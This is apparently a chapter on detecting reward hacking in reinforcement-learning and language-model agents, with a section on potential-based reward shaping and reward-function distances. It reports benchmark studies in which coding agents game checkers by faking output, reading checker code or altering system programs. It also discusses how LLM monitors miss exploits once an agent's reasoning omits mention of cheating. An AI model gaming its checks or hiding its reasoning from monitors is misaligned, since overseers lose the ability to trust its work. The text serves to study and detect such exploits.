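Developers can rarely detect an exploit from the training score. When the warehouse robot starts throwing its box through the flawed wall, for example, its return rises from 0.36 to 0.77, which looks like ordinary progress.

Detecting an unintended strategy requires comparing the agent's behaviour or score with something else, such as a trusted policy, the agent's own predictions or a second simulator. The choice of comparison determines which errors can be detected. Comparing the agent's predictions with results shows where the agent is wrong about its environment, but not where a simulator differs from the real world or where the reward leaves out something the designer wanted.

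### Watching the agent

The simplest method is to have a person who knows what the designer wanted watch recordings of the agent. Jakob Foerster's team saw that its StarCraft II agents were leaving the area they controlled, and Bird and Layzell discovered their accidental radio on an oscilloscope. Watching can reveal any kind of unintended strategy that looks wrong, such as passing a box through a wall. But if a robot has learned to carry its box behind the wall rather than to the bay, its behavior looks correct until somebody moves the bay.

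Rare strategies are also easy to miss. If a strategy occurs in a share p of episodes, the chance of seeing it at least once in n randomly chosen recordings is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A reviewer needs to watch about 300 recorded episodes to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing a strategy that occurs in 1 per cent of episodes, and about 3,000 for one that occurs in 0.1 per cent.

Developers often use another language model to look for exploits in a programming agent's transcripts, because few people would read 3,000 of them. Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026), in *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*, tested how well six models do this. They had Claude Opus 4.5 write realistic conversations in which a programming assistant either exploited its task or worked honestly, and three software engineers checked them. The final set has 517 conversations, 268 of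 which contain exploits. In one, the user needs faster code, and the assistant raises the time limit instead of speeding up the code.

The models classified conversations one at a time and in groups of five or ten. The best model, GPT-5.2, had an F1 score of 45 per cent on single conversations and 63 per cent on groups. F1 accounts for both missed exploits and false alarms, and random guessing would score about 50 per cent on a set in which half the conversations contained exploits. Claude Opus 4.5 raised no false alarms on single conversations but missed most of the exploits. It also improved the most with groups of ten, gaining 34 percentage points. The models often failed to flag an exploit because the user had accepted the result or the assistant had openly described what it was doing.

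Grouping probably helps detection because an odd solution stands out among ordinary ones. If so, it should help less once most runs contain an exploit. Consistent with this, all the models identified the type of exploit more accurately when 90 per cent of the conversations in a group were honest than when 25 per cent were. A developer comparing repeated attempts at a task would therefore do best to start early in training, before most attempts contain the exploit. The test didn't measure this directly, because its groups consisted of separately invented conversations rather than repeated attempts at the same task.

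### Comparing the agent with one that people trust

A developer who already has a reasonably well-behaved policy can look for policies that act differently from it. Pan and colleagues built a test of this approach, Polynomaly, using their traffic and epidemic simulations. The detector receives a trusted policy, a small or medium-sized network with acceptable but unspectacular results, and must classify other policies as acceptable or problematic. The test has five tasks and 74 policies, 38 of them problematic. One of the researchers labelled the policies by their intended reward and left out the ambiguous ones, which probably makes the test easier than detection in practice.

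Their detectors run the unknown policy and ask, at regular intervals, what the trusted policy would have done in the same state. One measure of the difference is the Hellinger distance, which they define for action probabilities P and Q as

½ Σ (√P(a) − √Q(a))²

with the sum running over the possible actions a. The distance is 0 if the policies choose every action equally often and 1 if they never choose the same one. If a trusted robot throws its box with a probability of 1 per cent and an unknown one with a probability of 90 per cent, the distance is about 0.59. A detector can then take the average distance over the episode, or the range between the largest and smallest distance.

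The table shows how often each detector gave a problematic policy a higher score than an acceptable one. Guessing would achieve 50 per cent. The Jensen-Shannon divergence also measures the difference between two sets of probabilities.

| Task and flaw in the reward | Average Jensen-Shannon | Average Hellinger | Range of Hellinger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merging traffic, wrong weights | 81.0% | 81.0% | 76.2% |
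| Merging traffic, speed measured only near the merge | 74.6% | 74.6% | 57.1% |
| Merging traffic, speed instead of journey time | 52.7% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| Traffic bottleneck, wrong weights | 88.9% | 88.9% | 74.1% |
| Epidemic, political cost ignored | 45.2% | 59.5% | 88.1% |

Every detector scored below 60 per cent on at least one task. Whether a detector uses the average or the range of the distance from the trusted policy matters because some strategies depend on a few decisions. If the robot's policy differs from the trusted one by 0.59 at one step in twenty and matches it at the rest, the average distance is 0.03 and the range is 0.59. A policy that differs at every step would have a high average but could have a range near zero. Nobody knows which pattern an undiscovered exploit will have, so it makes sense to use both measures.

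Comparing an agent's behavior with a trusted policy's can reveal omissions in a reward without anyone specifying the intended reward. But this method flags differences whether or not they are harmful, so it would also flag a move as good and unusual as AlphaGo's move 37. It would not flag an exploit that the trusted policy already uses.

### Keeping a second score from the agent

In 2017, DeepMind's AI Safety Gridworlds gave each puzzle two scores, a reward that the agent received and a performance score that was hidden from it. In one puzzle, an agent has to water tomatoes but can also step onto a square that makes every tomato appear watered. The reward counts the tomatoes that appear watered, while the hidden score counts those that are actually watered. If the reward rises while the hidden score falls, the agent has found a strategy the designer did not intend.

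The most direct test for a flawed reward is to check the agent's behaviour against a second score that is not used in training, but the designer has to know what the reward left out. A designer who could write a perfect second score would usually train on it. In practice, the second score is often too expensive or slow for training, such as a person's judgement of the finished work, or it is only another partial measure.

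Checking only whether the stated and intended rewards rise and fall together can also mislead a developer. Pan and colleagues ran each trained agent 30 times and calculated the correlation between the two rewards. The correlation was positive in all but one of the settings they tested, even where training had lowered the intended reward. An agent's better episodes can score higher on both measures while its average intended reward is lower than a simpler agent's. It is therefore more useful to compare averages from different stages of training or from different agents.

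In programming tasks, tests that the agent cannot see are an easy hidden score. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) compared hidden tests with a language model that judges the solution and a check for changes to the test files, and verified all three against human review. The language model was highly effective in clear cases, and the hidden tests added very little. An honest but faulty program also fails hidden tests, as in the software projects that Zhao and colleagues studied. Deshpande and colleagues report low scores for language models as judges, but they had asked for subtle exploits.

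A hidden score also has to be inaccessible to the agent. NIST, the US standards agency, warns that this is especially hard to ensure when an agent can write and run code, since code gives it many new ways to interfere with the scoring.

### Comparing predictions with results

An agent that plans with a learned model predicts its own return, so a developer can run the plan and compare the actual return with the prediction. The faulty warehouse model predicts 0.46 for throwing the box at the repaired wall, but the real throw earns 0. In Doom, the agent scored 2,086 in the game simulated by its learned model and 193 in the real game. A large gap shows that the agent's model of its environment was wrong. This test does not detect the flaw in the simulator, where the predicted and actual returns for the throw are both 0.77.

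In *Dream-MPC*, Spieler and Behnke (2026) compared predicted and actual returns for a planner that generates a handful of candidate plans and improves each one with gradients from a learned model. The task was to swing up Acrobot, a simulated two-part pendulum. They trained the agent three times, tested it for ten episodes each time, and tracked the average difference during training. They describe the differences as quite small and conclude that the agent may not be exploiting its model. They suggest this could be because the planner looks only a short way ahead (15 steps in this version) and replans after every step, which lets it correct its mistakes.

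The result covers one task, and Spieler and Behnke caution that models of other environments might be less accurate. Such a test also needs a baseline, because even an unbiased model tends to overestimate the plan it ranks first. For five equally good plans with independent errors, the overestimate averages 1.16 standard deviations. A constant gap between predicted and actual results is less worrying than one that grows during training.

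A small gap between predicted and actual total reward can also hide errors that cancel out, as when the model overestimates the reward from a throw and underestimates the reward from what follows. A large gap may have a cause other than the model, as Sims and colleagues showed. It therefore helps to compare rewards at each step as well as in total.

If running the plan is dangerous, disagreement among several learned models can warn of a problem before the robot moves. MOReL uses this disagreement to decide when to apply its penalty. The method can detect gaps in the agent's data, but not flaws in the simulator that produced the data, such as the one that let the Open Ant slide on jittering feet.

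When uncertainty is used as a warning sign, its scale also matters. Spieler and Behnke measure uncertainty by taking several networks' estimates of a state's value and multiplying their average by their standard deviation. Doubling every reward therefore doubles the agent's return but quadruples this measure. This may help explain why adding the measure as a penalty to an existing planner, TD-MPC2, reduced its return on a reaching task for a simulated humanoid from 5,037 to 399 but hardly changed its average return on another set of tasks. On the reaching task, a high value of the measure was evidently a poor indicator of a bad plan.

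### Using a second simulator or the laws of physics

To find errors in a simulator, a developer needs to compare it with something else. The real system is the best comparison, but a second simulator, written by other people, is cheaper and can't be physically damaged. A strategy that depends on a quirk of one simulator will probably fail in the other. For example, the walk around the warehouse wall should earn about 0.36 in both simulators, but the throw would earn 0 instead of 0.77 in any simulator with a solid wall.

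Changing one simulator setting is sometimes enough to reveal an unintended strategy. Suppose a robot throws a box 30 centimetres wide at 20 metres per second towards a wall 10 centimetres thick. If the simulator checks for collisions every 0.025 seconds, the box travels 50 centimetres between checks and can be fully in front of the wall at one check and fully behind it at the next. With checks every 0.01 seconds, the box travels only 20 centimetres between them, so it must overlap the wall during at least one check.

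Replaying a policy in a second simulator can miss an exploit if both simulators share the flaw, which is likely if they take the same shortcut to save time. It can also raise false alarms, because policies without an exploit lose some return when friction or motor delays change, so a sudden collapse in return is better evidence than a modest drop. A replay would not catch the car that waits forever on the ramp, because its reward is at fault and it would wait in any traffic simulator. It would also miss a robot that has learned the wrong goal, unless the second simulator put the bay somewhere else.

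In *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*, Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025) apply a similar idea to the scoring itself. A stress test changes something that should not affect the quality of the agent's work and checks whether the score changes. They report that, in reinforcement learning tasks, 78.4 per cent of the flagged episodes were real cases and the method found 81.7 per cent of all real cases. However, in an earlier version of the paper, *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, they attributed the same two percentages to a set of six separate detectors, so it is unclear which method the figures describe.

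Physical laws provide a check that needs no second simulator. An object's energy should not increase by more than the work that motors and other forces do on it. The hide-and-seek agents, for example, launched themselves into the air from ramps. An agent that weighs 50 kilograms and runs at 3 metres per second has 225 joules of kinetic energy, enough to rise about half a metre. If it rises two metres, it gains 980 joules of potential energy. Unless its motors supplied the other 755, the simulator has created energy from nothing.

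Each physical check detects only some flaws. Box surfing would pass the energy test, because the force that moves the agent does physical work on it, but it would fail a momentum test, because the agent and its box speed up together without pushing against anything else. A box that skips through a wall keeps its energy and momentum, so the developer has to check whether its path crosses a solid object. Physical checks are also hard to apply to a world model that produces only video, because developers can't read masses or forces directly from the video.

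### Sending agents to look for faults

The methods above detect an exploit only after an agent happens to find it. Developers can also train an agent to look for exploits, as some game studios do to find places where players can get stuck or leave the map. Such an agent may receive little or no reward for playing well. Developers often reward it for reaching unfamiliar states, for instance with a reward of 1/√n on the nth visit to the same state. The reward for the hundredth visit is then a tenth of the reward for the first, so the agent keeps moving on to other states. In the warehouse, the agent would soon try throwing the box at every part of the wall, and an automatic check could report any box that reached the other side without going around.

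This approach can find flaws in the environment before anyone trains the main agent. It cannot prove that none remain, and it may report many oddities that would never benefit an ordinary agent. Someone also has to specify what counts as a fault, because novelty alone does not show that a box passing through a wall is one.

In *Terminal Wrench*, Bercovich, Segal and colleagues (2026) gave language-model agents 1,860 tasks from five public benchmarks. The agents work at a computer's command line, for example to set up a server or train a model, and an automatic checker decides whether they have succeeded. They were told to look for ways to pass the checker without solving the task as intended. After more than 40,000 attempts, 395 tasks looked suspicious, and a second, more thorough round confirmed 331 of them, or about 18 per cent of the 1,860.

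The published collection contains those 331 environments, 3,632 recorded exploits and 2,352 honest solutions for comparison. In 2,243 of the exploits, the agent submitted a program that passed the tests but did no meaningful work. The agent made up the expected output in 1,071, read the checker's code or its answers in 529, and replaced or altered system programs in 428. An exploit can belong to several groups. Most of the flaws were specific to one task, so a general fix to the testing software would not remove them.

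The three models had very different success in searching for unintended strategies. Claude Opus 4.6 solved the task as intended in 42 per cent of its second-round attempts, even though it was told to look for a way around it. GPT-5.4 did so in 9 per cent and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 2 per cent. A developer who tests with only one model could therefore wrongly conclude that the environment is sound, because that model may have solved the task as intended or lacked the skill to find a flaw.

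In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) deliberately planted flaws in 21 text-based games by adding a simulated file system containing opportunities to cheat. In some games, a hidden file holds the solution. In others, the rules have a bug. For example, one version of the Tower of Hanoi puzzle lets the player put a large disk on a smaller one. In two-player games, the agent can read its opponent's instructions or insert text into them. Because the researchers know where each flaw is, a simple program can record every use of it without a person or a language model having to judge.

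Twelve models each played five series of three games in every environment. On average, a model used a planted flaw in 17.2 per cent of its series. The rate was 34.8 per cent for bugs in the rules and 3.8 per cent for inserting text into the opponent's instructions. How often a model used one kind of flaw poorly predicted how often it used another. For example, GLM-5.1 read its opponent's instructions in 60 per cent of series but altered them in only 5.7 per cent. In a separate test with ten consecutive games of Wordle, a word-guessing puzzle, a model that had used the hidden solution once almost always used it again.

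Researchers can plant flaws to measure how readily an agent exploits its designer's omissions, but this does not help them find existing omissions. Roth and colleagues also concede that their counts can include innocent cases. An agent may open another file while exploring, which the instructions for Wordle did not forbid, and a weak agent may break a rule by accident and trigger the bug.

### When most alarms are false

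Bercovich and colleagues also used the recordings in Terminal Wrench to measure how well a monitor detects exploits. They had GPT-5.4 read each run and give it a suspicion score between 0 and 1. It saw the exploits in three forms: complete, with the agent's reasoning rewritten to remove any mention of cheating, and with only the agent's actions and their results. With the alarm threshold set so that 5 per cent of honest runs triggered it, the monitor caught 82 per cent of the complete exploits, 62 per cent of the rewritten ones and 44 per cent of those without reasoning.

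The agents had been told to cheat, so they may have discussed cheating more openly in their reasoning than they would in ordinary use. The honest runs have exactly the same average score in all three comparisons, which suggests that the researchers removed reasoning only from the exploits. If so, the 44 per cent comes from comparing exploits without reasoning to honest runs that still had it, and removing reasoning from both could give a higher or lower figure.

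Even a monitor that matched the best of these results would raise mostly false alarms if exploits were rare. If a developer monitored 10,000 runs and 1 per cent, or 100, contained an exploit, the monitor would flag 5 per cent of the other 9,900. That would be 495 false alarms and at most 100 correct ones.

| What the monitor sees | Exploits caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
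| Actions and full reasoning | 82 | 495 | 14% |
| Actions and rewritten reasoning | 62 | 495 | 11% |
| Actions only | 44 | 495 | 8% |

A monitor with access only to the agent's actions is still useful for choosing which runs people should review. A reviewer who checks its 539 alarms will find exploits about eight times as often as one who picks runs at random. But an automatic rule that punished the agent after every alarm would punish more than ten legitimate runs for every exploit, and would leave 56 exploits unpunished.

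Raising the threshold or requiring two monitors to agree reduces false alarms but misses more exploits. If two monitors had these error rates and made mistakes independently, about 44 per cent of the alarms they agreed on would be correct, but they would catch only 19 of the 100 exploits. Real monitors would probably do worse, because two language models tend to miss similar things. Mistakes are more likely to be independent if a monitor is combined with a different sort of check, such as a record of which files the agent opened.

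Detecting that a policy regularly uses an exploit is much easier than determining whether one particular run contains it. Over 100 runs, a policy that never exploits its task would trigger about 5 alarms. A policy that exploits its task in half of them would trigger about 24, even if the monitor has access only to actions. This difference is easy to detect unless the monitor misses the same exploit every time. However, a policy that exploits its task in only one run out of 100 would be indistinguishable from one that never does.

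The figures are also a reason to keep the agent's reasoning available to the monitor and to be careful about using the monitor's score in training. Pan and colleagues warn that training an agent against a detector optimises the agent to get past it. The agent could do so by giving up the exploit, or by continuing to use it and leaving the revealing remarks out of its reasoning. The drop from 82 to 62 per cent gives an idea of how much worse the monitor would perform in the second case.

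## Which reward functions stay correct when the dynamics are unknown?

An agent that steers a bicycle at random will almost never reach a distant goal, so it learns very little from a reward for arriving. Designers therefore often add smaller rewards for progress, a practice called reward shaping. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments they rewarded it for driving towards the goal but did not punish it for driving away. According to their account, quoted in Klassen's slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), the bicycle circled its starting point at a distance of 20 to 50 metres. Part of every circle brought it closer to the goal and earned reward, and the rest carried no penalty. The four-legged robot that kept approaching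 its cube and backing away earned reward through the same kind of loop.

A small version shows the arithmetic. Put the bicycle on a straight road, two steps from a goal worth 3, with γ = 0.9. Each step closer earns an extra 1 and each step away earns nothing. Riding straight to the goal returns

1 + 0.9 × (1 + 3) = 4.6

Stepping closer and back again forever returns

1 + 0.9² + 0.9⁴ + … = 1 / (1 − 0.81) ≈ 5.3

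The best policy for this reward never arrives.

Increasing the reward for reaching the goal can stop the agent from turning back, but whether it does depends on dynamics the designer may not know. If the goal is worth 4, riding straight there returns 5.5, and the agent has no reason to turn back. But if a kerb in front of the goal makes the last step fail half of the time, leaving the bicycle where it was, riding to the goal returns about 5.1, and going back and forth is again the better policy.

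### Extra rewards that cancel

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of extra reward that is safe without such knowledge. The designer chooses a potential Φ, a function that gives each state a number, and adds the following to the reward for moving from state s to state s′:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Extra rewards of this form never change which policies are optimal, whatever the dynamics and original reward. Any other form of extra reward changes the optimal policies for some combination of dynamics and original reward.

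The safety of the form follows from adding up the extra rewards over an episode:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

In the sum, γΦ(s₁) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and so does γ²Φ(s₂). After n steps, only γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀) remains. If the episode goes on forever and Φ is bounded, γⁿΦ(sₙ) goes to zero. If the episode ends, the designer must set the end state's potential to zero, because otherwise the leftover term would reward ending in some states rather than others. That leaves −Φ(s₀), and the agent has no influence over where it starts, so every policy's return changes by the same amount. The transition probabilities do not appear in the sum, so this holds whatever the dynamics are.

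For the bicycle, a natural potential is minus the distance to the goal, so Φ is −2 at the start, −1 one step from the goal and 0 at the goal. With the goal worth 3, as at first, the two schemes compare as follows:

| | Simple bonus | Potential-based reward |
|---|---|---|
| Extra for stepping from distance 2 to 1 | 1 | 1.1 |
| Extra for stepping from distance 1 to the goal | 1 | 1 |
| Extra for stepping back from distance 1 to 2 | 0 | −0.8 |
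| Return for riding to the goal | 4.6 | 4.7 |
| Return for going back and forth forever | 5.3 | 2.0 |

Without extra rewards, the two policies return 2.7 and 0. The potential raises both returns by exactly 2, so riding to the goal is still better by 2.7. Klassen notes that near-optimal policies also remain near-optimal, since the gaps between policies stay the same.

### Why no other form is safe everywhere

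The other half of the theorem concerns designers who do not know the dynamics. Suppose a scheme's extra rewards do not cancel, so the agent collects different totals on two routes from the same state. With the simple bonus, the agent collects 1.9 in extra rewards by riding to the goal and 5.3 by going back and forth, a difference of 3.4. One can then construct an environment in which the agent can choose either route and the original reward favours riding to the goal by less than 3.4. Adding the bonus makes the agent go back and forth instead. This happened in the example where the goal was worth 3, because the original reward favoured riding to the goal by only 2.7.

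This construction fails only if all routes from a state give the same total extra reward. In *Calculus on MDPs*, Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022) prove that extra rewards with this property always have the form that Ng and colleagues found. They compare the property to gravity, where the energy needed to climb a hill depends on the heights of the start and end points, not on the path.

Partial knowledge of the dynamics does not, in general, make more kinds of bonus safe. The original proof allowed for moves from any state to any other, but a designer can often rule some out. For example, a warehouse robot cannot teleport, even if nobody knows where all the walls are. Jenner and colleagues show that potential-based rewards remain the only safe addition when such moves are ruled out, as long as, wherever the agent might move to either of two states, different actions could take it to each.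 Complete knowledge can make other bonuses safe. A designer who knows that there is no kerb can safely use the simple bonus with a goal worth 4.

Small departures from the formula can matter. Parr (2024) mentions in *Shaping* that engineers sometimes leave out the discount and use Φ(s′) − Φ(s). Suppose the warehouse robot starts 2 metres from the bay, on the wrong side of the wall, and its extra reward at each step is the reduction in its distance from the bay. The way around the wall takes it 1 metre further away on each of the first nine steps, then 1 metre closer on each of the next eleven. The later gains are discounted more than the earlier losses, so with γ = 0.95 the extra rewards add up to about −2.0. The delivery adds only 0.36, so the robot does better by standing still.

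With the discount restored, standing still earns an extra 0.1 at every step. Over time this adds up to 2, the same as the total extra reward for the walk. The choice between standing still and walking then depends only on the reward for the delivery, as it should.

### A guess that experience can correct

Under the theorem, a designer can choose any potential, but some help much more than others. The ideal potential is the value of each state under the best policy. With that potential, the value of every state in the shaped problem is zero, and the agent needs to look only one step ahead. Calculating those values requires knowing the dynamics, so in practice the designer has to guess. In one experiment that Klassen describes, an agent crosses a grid, and each move succeeds with a probability of 0.8 and otherwise goes in a random direction. The distance to the goal divided by 0.8 gives a rough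 estimate of the number of steps needed, and the potential is the negative of that estimate.

A wrong guess in the potential function Φ does no lasting harm. Wiewiora (2003) proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that giving a Q-learning agent potential-based rewards has the same effect as raising its initial estimates Q(s, a) by Φ(s) and giving it no extra rewards. Given the same experience, both agents update their estimates by the same amounts, and under almost all the usual rules for choosing actions they behave identically. The potential therefore works like an initial estimate that experience gradually replaces. By contrast, an agent given a simple bonus for progress receives it again on every lap, however much it has learned.

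But a bad potential can still waste a lot of time. Wiewiora points out that when initial estimates are too low, the time an agent needs to first find the goal may grow exponentially with the number of states and actions. Optimistic estimates avoid this in an environment without randomness. The theorem is about optimal policies, so it may not apply to an agent whose training stops early.

Accounts differ on how widely engineers use the method. Parr tells students that everybody changed how they shape rewards after the 1999 paper. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, a study of a running humanoid robot, finds that most successful reinforcement learning in robotics has used simpler bonuses without the method's guarantee. The theorem implies only that the safety of those bonuses depended on the particular robot and task, not that they caused harm.

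### Rewards learned under one set of dynamics

Designers who cannot write down a reward function can try to learn one from data. In inverse reinforcement learning, an algorithm observes somebody's behaviour and infers a reward that would explain it. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) worked out how much various kinds of data can reveal about a reward when the amount of data is unlimited.

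They let the reward R(s, a, s′) depend on the next state as well as on the current state and action. What an action is worth then depends on its average reward over the possible next states:

R̄(s, a) = Σ p(s′ | s, a) R(s, a, s′)

If two reward functions have the same averages, they give every action the same value. If the demonstrator chose actions by those values, no number of demonstrations can distinguish between the two functions.

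Suppose the warehouse robot can slide a box down a ramp. On the training floor, half of the boxes tip over. In a new warehouse, nine in ten tip over.

| | Reward if upright | Reward if tipped | Average on the training floor | Average on the new floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Learned reward | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

Suppose also that carrying the box down by hand is worth 0.6 under either reward. On the training floor, the robot carries its boxes whichever reward it has, so nothing seems wrong. On the new floor, a robot with the learned reward slides them down the ramp and tips over nine in ten. The robot can predict that this will happen, but the training data never determined which outcome was the good one.

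The learned reward could be even further off. Suppose it is x for an upright box and y for a tipped one. It only has to match the average on the training floor, so 0.5x + 0.5y = 0.5. For the average on the new floor to be 10, 0.1x + 0.9y must also equal 10. Both equations hold if x is about −11.4 and y is about 12.4. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that wherever the new dynamics differ from the old, some reward function fits the old averages exactly and gives any chosen averages under the new dynamics.

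The theorem's claim that the averages can be anything one likes depends on rewards being unbounded. If 51 per cent of boxes tip over instead of 50, an average of 10 requires rewards of about −475 and 476. If all rewards must lie between 0 and 1, the learned and true averages can differ by at most 0.02 after this change. The theorem is therefore most worrying when the dynamics change a lot or a neural network can output rewards of any size.

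Making the reward depend only on the state and action would remove this ambiguity but not solve the warehouse problem. The robot would learn that sliding a box is worth 0.5, a value that depends on how likely the box is to tip over on the training floor. On the new floor, the correct value is 0.1.

Other data can show which reward function is correct. If people compare short clips of an upright box and a tipped one, they directly reveal which outcome they prefer. Skalse and colleagues show that unlimited comparisons determine the reward of every transition possible in training. This result assumes a specific pattern of mistakes, in which people err more often when two clips are close in value, and it does not determine the rewards for transitions that become possible only later. Data from several environments can also help. If the algorithm could learn the true averages on both floors, 0.5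 and 0.1, the only solution would be a reward of 1 for an upright box and 0 for a tipped one.

### Wrong assumptions about somebody else's world

Inverse reinforcement learning also depends on the dynamics, because inferring what somebody wants from their actions requires assuming what those actions lead to. For example, a worker might carry boxes around a solid wall while the algorithm relies on the flawed simulator, in which boxes pass through the wall. In that simulator, throwing a box returns 0.77 and walking returns 0.36, so the algorithm can explain the worker's choice only by inferring a dislike of throwing worth at least 0.41. A robot with the inferred reward would have no reason to throw a box even through an open hatch.

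Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give a general test for wrong assumptions. A method tolerates a wrong assumption only if the observed behaviour is what its assumptions would predict for an equivalent reward, such as one that ranks all policies in the same order. Wrong assumptions about the dynamics can fail this test badly. Demonstrations determine at most the average rewards under the dynamics that the algorithm assumes. By the theorem about the two floors, wherever the true dynamics differ from the assumed ones, the demonstrations do not determine the true average rewards.

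Even a small mistake about the dynamics can lead to a wrong conclusion about the reward. In the warehouse, a mistake about one wall was enough to suggest a dislike that the worker did not have. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) cites Viano et al. (2021), who studied wrong dynamics and proposed an algorithm meant to be more robust to them.

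### Comparing rewards without training a policy

The usual way to check a learned reward is to train a policy on it and score that policy by the true reward. This takes a lot of computation, and a poor score may come from poor training rather than a wrong reward. A good score is also evidence only about the test environment. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis et al., 2021) gives the example of a user who likes state A best, then B, then C, and a learned reward that ranks them A, C, B. The agent goes to A and passes the test. If A later becomes unreachable, the agent goes to C, the state the user likes least.

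They proposed a distance between reward functions called EPIC, short for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison. It ignores potential-based rewards and changes of scale, since neither affects which policies are optimal. The calculation first puts each reward function into a standard form:

C(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γm(s′) − m(s) − γm̄

Here m(s) is the average reward for moving from s to a randomly drawn state by a randomly drawn action, and m̄ is the average of m over randomly drawn starting states. If somebody has added a potential to R, the first term contains γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). The second term contains −γΦ(s′), the third contains +Φ(s), and the last removes the constants left over. The distance between two standardised rewards with correlation ρ is then

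√((1 − ρ) / 2)

It is 0 for equivalent rewards, about 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for exact opposites.

"Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions" gives an example of two reward functions for a small grid with a cliff. If every move succeeds, both have the same optimal policy, so training a policy on each would reveal no difference. If the floor is slippery, the optimal policy for one of them takes a longer route to avoid falling. The EPIC distance between the two is 0.27, whereas a distance of 0 would mean they had the same optimal policies whatever the dynamics.

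Gleave and colleagues also prove a guarantee that holds under any dynamics. If an agent has the best policy for reward B instead of the best policy for reward A, the return it loses, measured by A, is at most

16 K ‖R_A‖ D / (1 − γ)

where D is the EPIC distance and ‖R_A‖ measures the size of A's rewards. K measures how well the transitions in the comparison cover those that the two policies would make, and is larger when the coverage is poor. For a warehouse with 100 states and four actions, a comparison that covers all conceivable transitions equally can have a K of up to 40,000. With γ = 0.95, the distance is then multiplied by up to 12.8 million, even before the size of the rewards comes in. In the worst case, therefore, only a distance extremely close to zero is reassuring. Leaving out implausible transitions lowers K, but the designer has to know which ones are implausible.

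A large distance between two reward functions may be harmless. For example, if actions have no effect in an environment, all policies earn the same return under each reward function.

### What knowledge of the dynamics adds

EPIC evaluates rewards on moves that cannot happen in the training environment, so that it covers every possible environment. If the reward is a neural network trained on real experience, its outputs for these moves are likely to be arbitrary, because its training data contained nothing like them. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a household robot that teleports across a room.

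Their alternative, DARD (Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance), keeps EPIC's formula but uses a model of the dynamics to draw the random states from those that could follow s or s′. They tested both distances on a simulated robot arm that has to reach a target. The table compares four reward functions with the true one and gives the average true return of policies trained on each. Training on the true reward gave an average return of 82.4.

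| Reward function | DARD distance | EPIC distance | True return |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward with a potential added | 0 | 0 | 78.4 |
| The same, but random on impossible moves | 0 | 0.529 | 83.4 |
| Network trained on reward values | 0.050 | 0.182 | 82.3 |
| Network trained on comparisons | 0.064 | 0.165 | 32.8 |

The network trained on comparisons has a smaller EPIC distance to the true reward than the one trained on reward values, although its policies did far worse. DARD ranks the two correctly, but its distances differ by only 0.014 while the returns differ by about 50, so DARD distance is a poor predictor of how much worse a policy will be.

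DARD's accuracy also depends on its model of the dynamics. When Wulfe and colleagues replaced the true dynamics with a learned model, most distances hardly changed. But for the robot arm, with transitions from an expert policy, small errors in the predicted states made several rewards look closer to the true one than they were. Wulfe and colleagues also advise against using DARD when all the moves available from a state earn nearly the same reward, as often happens in robotics with short time steps, because noise then dominates the comparison. DARD has no guarantee like EPIC's. Jenner and colleagues add that it still evaluates some impossible moves.

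*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) also objects to EPIC's guarantee, because it depends on the size of the rewards rather than on the difference in return between the best and worst policies. Suppose two reward functions both give a million for teleporting into the bay, which is impossible, and are exact opposites for every possible move. The shared million makes them almost perfectly correlated, so their EPIC distance is close to 0, even though the best policy for one is the worst for the other.

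Their own family of distances, also called STARC, uses the dynamics to ignore differences that leave all the average rewards unchanged. A STARC distance is zero exactly when two rewards rank all policies in the same order. A small distance guarantees a small loss, as a share of the gap between the best and worst policies, and a large distance guarantees that a substantial loss is possible. In 49,152 comparisons in small random environments, one STARC distance had a correlation of 0.856 with the actual loss, compared with 0.782 for DARD and 0.778 for EPIC. Estimates in larger environments can be rough. On a robot-arm task, the estimated distance between the true reward and the same reward with a potential added was 0.90 when it should have been 0, although the estimates put the four rewards in the test in the expected order.

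These stronger guarantees apply only to the dynamics used in the calculation. On the training floor, the two rewards for sliding boxes have a STARC distance of 0 because their averages are the same, even though one rewards upright boxes and the other tipped ones. EPIC would detect the difference, since it compares rewards for individual outcomes. The STARC paper proposes using the dynamics of the environment where the robot will work, which requires at least some samples from it. An engineer who cannot get samples is better off with EPIC, as long as the rewards are reliable on moves nobody has seen.

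### A wrong reward stays wrong

All of these methods must start from a correct reward. In the flawed simulator, a potential based on the distance to the bay raises the returns of throwing and walking by the same amount, so throwing stays ahead. The potential might even help the robot discover the throw sooner by guiding it towards the bay.

Measuring the distance to the true reward requires knowing that reward, which Gleave and colleagues say is rarely possible outside benchmarks. They suggest comparing rewards learned by different methods or from different data, and trusting those in a large group that agree. This can expose a mistake that only one method makes. But if the bay was behind the wall in all the data, every method might learn to reward "box behind the wall", and the distances between the learned rewards would be small.

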